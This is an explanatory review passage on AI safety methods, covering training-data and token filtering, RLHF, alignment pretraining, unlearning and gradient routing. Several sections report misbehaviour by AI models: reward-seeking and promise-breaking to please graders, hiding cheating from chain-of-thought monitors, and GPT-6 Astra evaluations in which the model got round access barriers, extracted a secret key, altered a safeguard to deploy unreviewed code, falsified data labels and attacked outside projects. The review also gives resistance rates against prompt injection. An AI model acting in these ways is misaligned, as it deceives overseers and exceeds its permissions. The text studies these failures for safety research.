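Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to count heavily against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages, whether its tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of related knowledge. He also asked whether the company had run all the experiments behind its conclusions or extrapolated from simpler ones.

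His most practical question was whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless text on related subjects. He said this had prevented most of the damage to general biology in his own team's models. Chen and colleagues also replaced what they removed, but they describe matching only the number of examples, not the subject. If Anthropic's broader filters did the same, better replacement might have reduced the harm to science that Wei feared, though people who work on the removed subject would still have a model trained without that material.

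For those people O'Brien proposed a second model. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered text, then continue training a copy on the removed documents. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, and registered biologists would get the other. If the removed text were 8% of the corpus, as with EleutherAI's strong filter, one pass over it would add roughly 8% to pretraining compute. The developer would also have to repeat post-training and safety testing for the second model, which might well be the larger expense. Anthropic's classifier exemptions serve the same users with a single model, but under O'Brien's scheme someone who jailbroke the public model would have less to extract.

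Wei's comparison has little bearing on open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifiers out. O'Brien's later doubts about filtering the training data of such models concerned further training and documents in the prompt, not classifiers.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Much of the harm to a model's scientific knowledge comes from discarding whole documents. An article on hydroponic farming may contain one clause about salmonella, and a document-level filter has to either keep the clause or discard the whole article. In the educational web text that Rathi and Radford used, their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. The classifier also missed a lot of medical text, since about 77% of all documents contained some medical tokens.

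Rathi, a researcher at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford, an independent researcher, chose medicine as the forget domain because their models were too small to show any real weapons ability. They tried two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking leaves a medical token in place as context for the words that follow, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it. Masking keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

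Both methods need a label for every token. No such labels existed, so the researchers made them using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. They took an existing autoencoder for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had Claude models describe its features and sort the descriptions, and kept 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. They then spread the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

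Running Gemma over an entire corpus would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead labelled a sample and used 8.2 million tokens of it to train a classifier that needs far less compute, built on language models with 224 million parameters. One model reads the text forwards and another backwards, because the words on either side of "virus", for example, can show whether it is a medical or a computing term. A probe then classifies the text from the models' combined activations. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for ModernBERT-Large, a general-purpose network that EleutherAI had fine-tuned for its own filter. By the usual rules of thumb, running a 224-million-parameter network once over each token takes about 4% of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on the same tokens, and about 1% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

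### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report their main result as a compute slowdown. They train a model on filtered text and measure its loss on medical articles, meaning how badly it predicts them. They then use a series of unfiltered models to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that estimate. For 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal.

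The ratio is easier to picture as a model size. The researchers trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the calculation runs:

- Training the filtered model: 6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.
- Divided by 30: 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, enough for an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters.
- Divided by 7,000: 5.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, enough for one of about 22 million.

On medical text, token removal reduces a 1.8-billion-parameter model to roughly the level of one eighty times smaller. The exact multiple probably depends on extrapolating a fitted curve, because the smallest model in the paper's main series, at 61 million parameters, was larger than that. The ranking of the methods is more certain, since token filtering beat document filtering at every size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

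A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort, because the attacker starts from a finished model that already handles English and general science and only has to teach it medicine. Rathi and Radford measured the effort separately by training each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted subjects. Matching the unfiltered model took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal. Token removal was therefore about nine times as resistant to retraining as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than two hundred times as large. Larger models also needed less retraining in proportion to their original training.

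The slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical prose on average, not whether it can use a document in its prompt, plan an experiment or cause harm. Loss masking alters that prediction directly, so the researchers also gave the largest models exams and open questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On consumers' health questions, token filtering made answers three or four times worse for relevance and coherence and ten to twenty times worse for correctness. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

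### The cost to biology, and an unexpected help with refusals

That answer also shows a drawback of filtering for ordinary users. The model had not learned to respond that it lacked the information. A company that removed a subject this thoroughly would have to train the model to decline questions about it, or customers would receive nonsense worded as fact.

Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. This was better than expected, because earlier work on toxic language had suggested that models need to see bad text to recognise it. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often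 as medical ones.

The researchers attribute this to how easily a model can tell words it was trained on from words it never learned, which is almost all this refusal task requires. The same shortcut limits how finely refusals can be controlled within the subject. Models trained with token filtering were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble allowing one and refusing the other.

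Token filtering slightly lowered scores in the neighbouring field of biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. In a series of 521-million-parameter models trained with 3% to 50% of their tokens removed, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. Stricter filtering still made the models worse at everything.

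Discarding text may also weaken very large models more generally. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on a sample of the web with models trained on versions of it produced by common quality filters. Given enough compute, the models trained on the unfiltered sample performed better. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text, so a safety filter that keeps over 90% should do far less harm. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without a filter becomes the best option at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about four million times the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B.

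### How much of Wei's argument remains

Token filtering weakens Wei's claim that a filter must also remove a large amount of useful science, because it removes unwanted material more effectively than document filtering and keeps more of the rest. But the experiment removed nearly all of clinical medicine, including virology, immunology and pharmaceuticals, while Wei was concerned with removing a small dangerous area from a subject that the company wants to keep. Weapons-related biology shares most of its vocabulary and methods with vaccine research, so it would be harder to label correctly, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering noticeably less effective.

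His point about looking things up still mostly holds. EleutherAI's filtered models performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, and Rathi and Radford themselves warn that capable models might learn from a few examples found by a search tool. Some readers of Wei's post went further, arguing that even a perfect filter leaves dangerous text on the internet, so the developer still needs a safeguard to stop the model from using it, and that safeguard would make the filter unnecessary.

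The argument holds only if classifiers are nearly perfect. They miss things, and filtering the training data could still reduce what gets through. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length about the problem, so a monitor has much more text in which to notice it. That is a good reason for a developer that hosts its model to use both filtering and classifiers, though they expect this effect and did not test it.

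There is little evidence from larger models. O'Brien said in early 2026 that EleutherAI wanted to measure how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. The largest published comparison appears to be Moonshot's, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the score on the company's hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81.0%. Like Anthropic's 33%, this drop can look small or large, because success fell by about a tenth while failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Reuters reported that Moonshot also removed cyber material from its reinforcement learning, so the difference can't be attributed to pretraining data alone. Even so, the result is close to what Wei described for biology, where narrow filtering left most of the dangerous ability in place.

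## Training behaviour into the weights with human and AI feedback

A model that keeps most of its dangerous knowledge has to learn when not to use it. Developers teach this in post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of web text into a useful assistant. Because this training changes what the model tends to do, it can also reduce misbehaviour that no user asked for.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a reward model

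The best-known account of RLHF is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to predict each token of these answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

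People can usually judge an answer faster than they can write one, so the contractors next ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer gives a single score instead of predicting the next token. For each pair, the training minimises

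loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the preferred answer, r₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is two points behind, the loss rises to 2.13. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

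Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of open-weight chat models, adds a margin to this formula. Annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model was trained to put a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was strong. Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be helpful but unsafe.

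The safety reward model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of Meta's held-out safety comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 94.3% when annotators thought one answer was significantly better, but 55.3% when they saw almost no difference. The reward model's score is therefore a good guide mainly when one answer is clearly better, but the next stage trains the language model to raise that score in subtle cases too.

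### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In the last stage the model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It tries to maximise

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. π is the answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.46 points of reward.

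The penalty exists because the reward model was trained only on answers like the starting model's. Its scores are unreliable on very different text, and enough optimisation will produce answers that score well for bad reasons. Meta found that reward-model accuracy could fall quickly as the chat model changed. It collected new comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions, so part of the seemingly fixed cost recurred with each round.

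Some developers now do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the starting model. Olmo 3's training on better and worse answers used DPO.

### Letting a model do the comparing

AI feedback replaces many of the human judgements with a model's. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The model then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a model reads two answers alongside a principle and picks the one that fits it better, and the reward model trains on these choices. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while the model compared them for harmlessness.

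By a rough calculation, AI feedback costs far less than human feedback. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. If each took an annotator five minutes, including writing the prompt, the total would be about 118,000 hours of work. A 70-billion-parameter AI judge reading 1,000 tokens per comparison would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for each one. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could process them all in about 140 hours, for around $280 at $2 an hour. A judge that reasoned at length before each verdict would cost many times more, but still far less than the annotators.

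AI feedback saves on human labelling, but a single AI judge repeats its own mistakes throughout the dataset. Human annotators make different mistakes from one another, so some of them average out. People also still have to write the principles and check the judge's ratings against human ones, though on far fewer examples.

### What the training cost

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues put it at about 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The second figure agrees with the 6ND rule for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

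- Pretraining: 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.
- Reinforcement learning: 60 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.6% of pretraining.

These are historical figures. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took nine days, or 16% of its cluster time. That is ten times InstructGPT's share, but the two aren't directly comparable because Olmo's includes failed and repeated runs. Reinforcement learning is also now a main way of improving reasoning and coding, so spending on it is a poor measure of spending on safety.

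None of these figures covers safety alone. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons include both safety and helpfulness. Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and in those the annotator preferred the safe answer. In the rest, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so the choice depended on a less clear-cut difference.

An open training set gives a better idea of safety's share. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reused Olmo 3's post-training data, in which 150,000 of 2.15 million example conversations (7%) and 26,000 of 270,000 preference pairs (just under 10%) concerned safety. If safety took the same share of Olmo's nine days, it would account for 1.1% to 1.5% of the cluster's time, or $31,000 to $43,000 of the $2.75 million total. This estimate is crude because examples differ in length and the data mix belongs to a different variant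 of the model. It also leaves out the work of producing the examples.

Most of the benefit may come from supervised fine-tuning, the cheapest stage. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on Google's usual data. The tests covered misalignment, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The scores were very similar, which suggests that reinforcement learning had added little to these properties. The researchers caution against applying this result to other model families. One reader suggested another explanation, that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning for safety.

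Safety training can make a reasoning model more expensive to run if it teaches the model to use its reasoning to follow policies, as OpenAI's training does. If a model wrote 50 extra tokens about policy before each 500-token answer, generation would cost 10% more.

### The alignment tax

After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses, and the contractors who rated the answers liked them just as much. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By the 2N rule, the smaller model takes less than a hundredth of the compute per token, so alignment training saved money for customers who wanted a model that follows instructions.

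Training on feedback can weaken abilities that nobody thought to test. Meta's third round of RLHF made Llama 2 worse at rhyming. The team noticed this by reading the model's poems, and responded by training on the best answers from all rounds so far.

Huang and colleagues reported in *Safety Tax* (2025) that training a finished reasoning model to refuse harmful requests made it safer but less accurate on reasoning problems. The order of training may matter, since they added safety training after the model had learned to reason. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra, its newest large model, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while also refusing fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers refusals but not reasoning accuracy, and the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

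### Adding well-behaved AI to the corpus

Post-training starts from a model already trained on a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and safety researchers' accounts of what might go wrong. Tice and colleagues tested whether this text affects the model's behaviour. Their baseline was the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI's biothreat experiment. They trained three more models on similar text. They removed most discussion of AI for the first, added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly for the second, and added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for the third. The added documents made up about 1% of training.

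To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the current AI's. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, but the team wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
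|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column matters most, because a model could do well on the article scenarios by memorising documents about them. Adding good examples worked about equally well on both sets. It also helped more than removing bad examples, even though the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

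The effect persisted after post-training. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, and with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model given good examples, which had become slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety data didn't match the problem, because Olmo's data mostly teaches models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests and rarely addresses deception or power-seeking. If so, a developer can spend heavily on safety data and barely reduce misalignment, one of the two main dangers.

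The method costs little. One training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, so 1% more text adds about 200 hours, or $400 at $2 an hour. The developer also has to generate about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples. If a 32-billion-parameter model wrote them all, generating them would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.5% of the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model, before counting reasoning or rejected drafts. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points, a larger drop than EleutherAI's weak filter caused on EleutherAI's tests.

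Most of the benefit also appeared when the team added the documents only in the last tenth of training. A developer can therefore try the method on an existing base model and revise a bad set of documents without retraining from scratch.

These results show which of two written options a small model rates as more likely for an AI assistant. They don't test how an agent behaves when it uses real tools on a long task, where it may never identify a choice as a moral one.

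### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety interventions at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. They used another model to rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger, turned the worst passages into requests followed by refusals, and in some runs marked harmful text with a special tag. Until the interventions began, the models were trained only on safe text. One further model was trained only on safe text throughout.

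Starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest base models with ordinary text generation. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe, as the earlier work on toxic language would suggest. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked better.

The best time to introduce the tag changed again when they used it during generation to discard continuations that the model rated as likely to lead to harmful text. The model then did best if it had learned the tag from the beginning of training. A developer would therefore need to know how it will run the model before choosing a schedule, though starting at 20% looks like a reasonable compromise for ordinary generation. Average ability ranged from 35.6% to 37.2% and was highest with the earliest start, so these small models showed no clear alignment tax.

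### Refusals that don't last

Sam and colleagues wanted a more robust method than ordinary refusal training. Earlier work they cite found that refusal training often affects mainly the first few tokens of an answer, and that harmless fine-tuning can erode its effect. Circuit breaking had the same weakness in EleutherAI's tests, which is one reason to try unlearning or to put dangerous knowledge in parts of the network that a developer can remove.

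Outsiders cannot retrain a hosted model's weights, so its refusals mainly need to withstand hostile prompts. OpenAI used automated attackers to generate training examples for Astra. On OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, the share of attempts the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 38 to about 2 per thousand.

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with a different set of hidden instructions and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A per-attempt score understates the remaining risk because a patient attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

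### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to aim for the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

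The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

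| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team tested whether the later model was simply more ready to believe documents, using trivial matters of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, across 14 coding tests. The late checkpoints sided more with the grader, but when the documents set two other authorities against each other, the preference stayed flat or changed comparatively little. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit faulty tests, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model.

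OpenAI did not release these o3 checkpoints, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more of the usual training would be enough. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward receives full reward, so the training does nothing to discourage reward-seeking. The model would also pass safety tests that it recognised as tests, and it might stop behaving well where it expected nobody to check.

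Cheating may spread into other behaviour. Anthropic showed in 2025 that models which learned to exploit flaws in its coding environments then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute, outside Anthropic's production systems, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

### A penalty on written reasoning

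Penalising a model for writing in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat seems an obvious remedy. Google did this by accident when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) recount in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the run was small and was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quoted its figures on the forum LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

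Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. At the start the model had kept quiet about 11.2% of its cheats, and by the end about 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of cheats, 100 cheats at the start became 126 at the end:

- At the start: 11 unmentioned and 89 discussed.
- At the end: 46 unmentioned and 80 discussed.

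On this estimate, unmentioned cheating quadrupled while openly discussed cheating fell by only a tenth. The 61% figure measures only what the model wrote, and cheating itself rose. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The mistake also weakens a second safeguard, because a monitor that reads the chain of thought then has less to find.

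### What OpenAI gained with Astra

Despite these failures, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by Astra, with monitoring as an additional layer. The company made changes throughout its training, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. It now applies its main alignment techniques, including training models to be honest about what they have done, at more stages of its most capable runs. Outsiders can't tell which change helped most or what any of them cost.

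The measured gains over Sol are large. Higher figures are worse:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same office tasks, with rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
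| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. The planted targets were alongside hacking exercises chosen for their extreme difficulty, where the incentive to cheat was strongest. OpenAI says it created no training tasks to match this test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere.

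The gains are smaller in more ordinary settings. In the office tasks, written rules about when to ask the user's permission cut Sol's rate by more than half without retraining. Customers get those rules by default, so for them the improvement is from 8.0% to 3.0%. In the simulated coding work, which replayed 54,218 tasks from OpenAI staff, serious flags fell from 73 to 34, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. Among the remaining serious cases, Astra extracted a service's secret key to read Slack messages and altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

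Astra also suspected in its reasoning that it might be in a test more often than Sol did, in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks compared with 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of all samples from Astra included a mention of being evaluated. Because of these mentions and because testing lasted three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

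The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Despite OpenAI's zero scores, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects, inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute is still studying whether this affected its choices.

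## Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts of the network

A developer may want to give vaccine researchers a model with virology knowledge and the public one without it. Unlearning, which retrains a finished model to suppress a subject, takes little compute, but further training quickly reverses it. Data filtering lasts longer, but each class of user then needs a separately trained model. Several research groups have tried to match filtering's durability with a single training run, by storing each sensitive subject in weights that the developer can later switch off.

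### Why unlearning wears off

Researchers usually compare new methods with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Like circuit breaking, it retrains a few layers of a finished model until the activations on unwanted text become useless. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, give its training objective, which in simplified notation is

loss = ‖h − c·u‖² + α‖k − k₀‖²

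Here h is the model's activation vector at one chosen layer for a token from the forget domain. The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets how far to push h along u. For a token of ordinary text, k is the current model's activation vector, k₀ is the original model's, and α sets how strongly training keeps the two close. Later layers therefore receive much the same noise for any question about viruses and nearly normal input for everything else.

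RMU training is short. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a small model in 250 updates of four passages each. The model's pretraining had taken 9,689 updates of 512 passages each.

Recovering the removed knowledge takes little compute. Jin and colleagues used RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, to cut its WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1% without lowering general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material filtered out, and the score rose to 78.3%. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, so this fine-tuning takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or a little over three H100-hours at good utilisation.

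Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it. After unlearning, a model may also easily learn a subject it never knew. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tested this with facts their model had never seen. They argue that unlearning controls what a model outputs at release, but not how strongly training on new text about the subject will change its weights.

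### Sending updates to chosen weights

In ordinary training, each passage produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change for every weight, and the optimiser changes them all. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the passage's label to choose which weights to change. If biology text mostly changes one small set of weights throughout pretraining, setting those weights to zero afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of biology.

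Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. It treats training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as the forget domain, the whole network runs but only the reserved weights change.
- For text confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are zero while the network runs, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For everything else, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.

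Mislabelled text ends up in the last group, and the researchers measured how much damage it does. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have been able to learn from all of it.

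The likely reason is that labelled Spanish makes the reserved weights good at Spanish early on, so later Spanish text mostly adjusts those weights even without a label. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish and English barely share a vocabulary, so they are much easier to separate than weapons research and vaccine research.

### What masking costs, and how long it lasts

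A harder test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the subject to be forgotten. In each layer, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP (the part that processes each token separately).

On general topics, the finished model did as well as an ordinary one trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). Six per cent of the $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model would be $165,000, and the developer would still have to pay for labels. By contrast, a filter that removed only biology articles left the model about 10% ahead of the ordinary one on general topics, because articles on other subjects replaced the biology articles. So the gap between masking and filtering is closer to 15 percentage points than to 6.

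In the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, masking had a compute penalty of 38%, compared with 67% for a broad filter that removed those subjects along with biology. A narrow filter had a penalty of 7%, but its model kept more knowledge of biology.

The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million biology tokens, the narrowly filtered model 85 million, and the broadly filtered and masked models 92 million each, or about two-thirds of all the biology in the original corpus. The sevenfold gap between 13 million and 92 million lies between the gaps that Rathi and Radford found for document filtering and token removal, on different text.

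Masking was less successful at producing a second model for biologists. With the reserved weights switched on, the default version was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version, which let biology text change more of the shared weights, matched an ordinary model trained with 30% less compute when the reserved weights were on, and one trained with 88% less when they were off.

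### A core and four modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), designed to serve both kinds of user. Each layer has a large core MLP that always runs and several small auxiliary MLPs, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds the outputs of the modules that are on. The data's label determines which auxiliary modules are used during training, and the provider chooses which to use afterwards. In many recent models, by contrast, the network selects experts for each token.

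In their main test, the rules for each batch of training text were:

- **Ordinary text:** the core runs and learns. In a fifth of these batches a randomly chosen auxiliary module also runs and learns, so that the core works equally well with or without one.
- **Restricted text:** the core and the matching module run. The module always learns, but the core learns from only about half of these batches.

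Modules for other subjects stay off and unchanged.

Roland and colleagues score the results by compute ratio. They record how an ordinary model's loss on each subject falls during training, fit a curve to it, and find the step at which that model was as good as the GRAM model finally became:

compute ratio = equivalent training steps ÷ the ordinary model's full training steps

A ratio of 1 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for the core and for permitted subjects, and as low as possible for withheld ones.

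On a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the "restricted" subjects were themes such as alien encounters, the ratios were:

| Method | Core | Permitted themes | Withheld themes | Withheld, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

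GRAM almost matches filtering, while retraining nearly reverses the unlearning. A ratio of 0.77 for a withheld theme is less poor than it looks, because predicting a story about aliens mostly takes knowledge of ordinary English. For the same reason, the ratio can't be used to tell how much specialist knowledge remains.

Letting the core learn from restricted text more often involves a trade-off. In the story model, letting it always learn from this text, rather than never, raised the ratio on permitted themes from 0.88 to 1.04 but also raised the ratio on withheld themes from 0.69 to 0.89.

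### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

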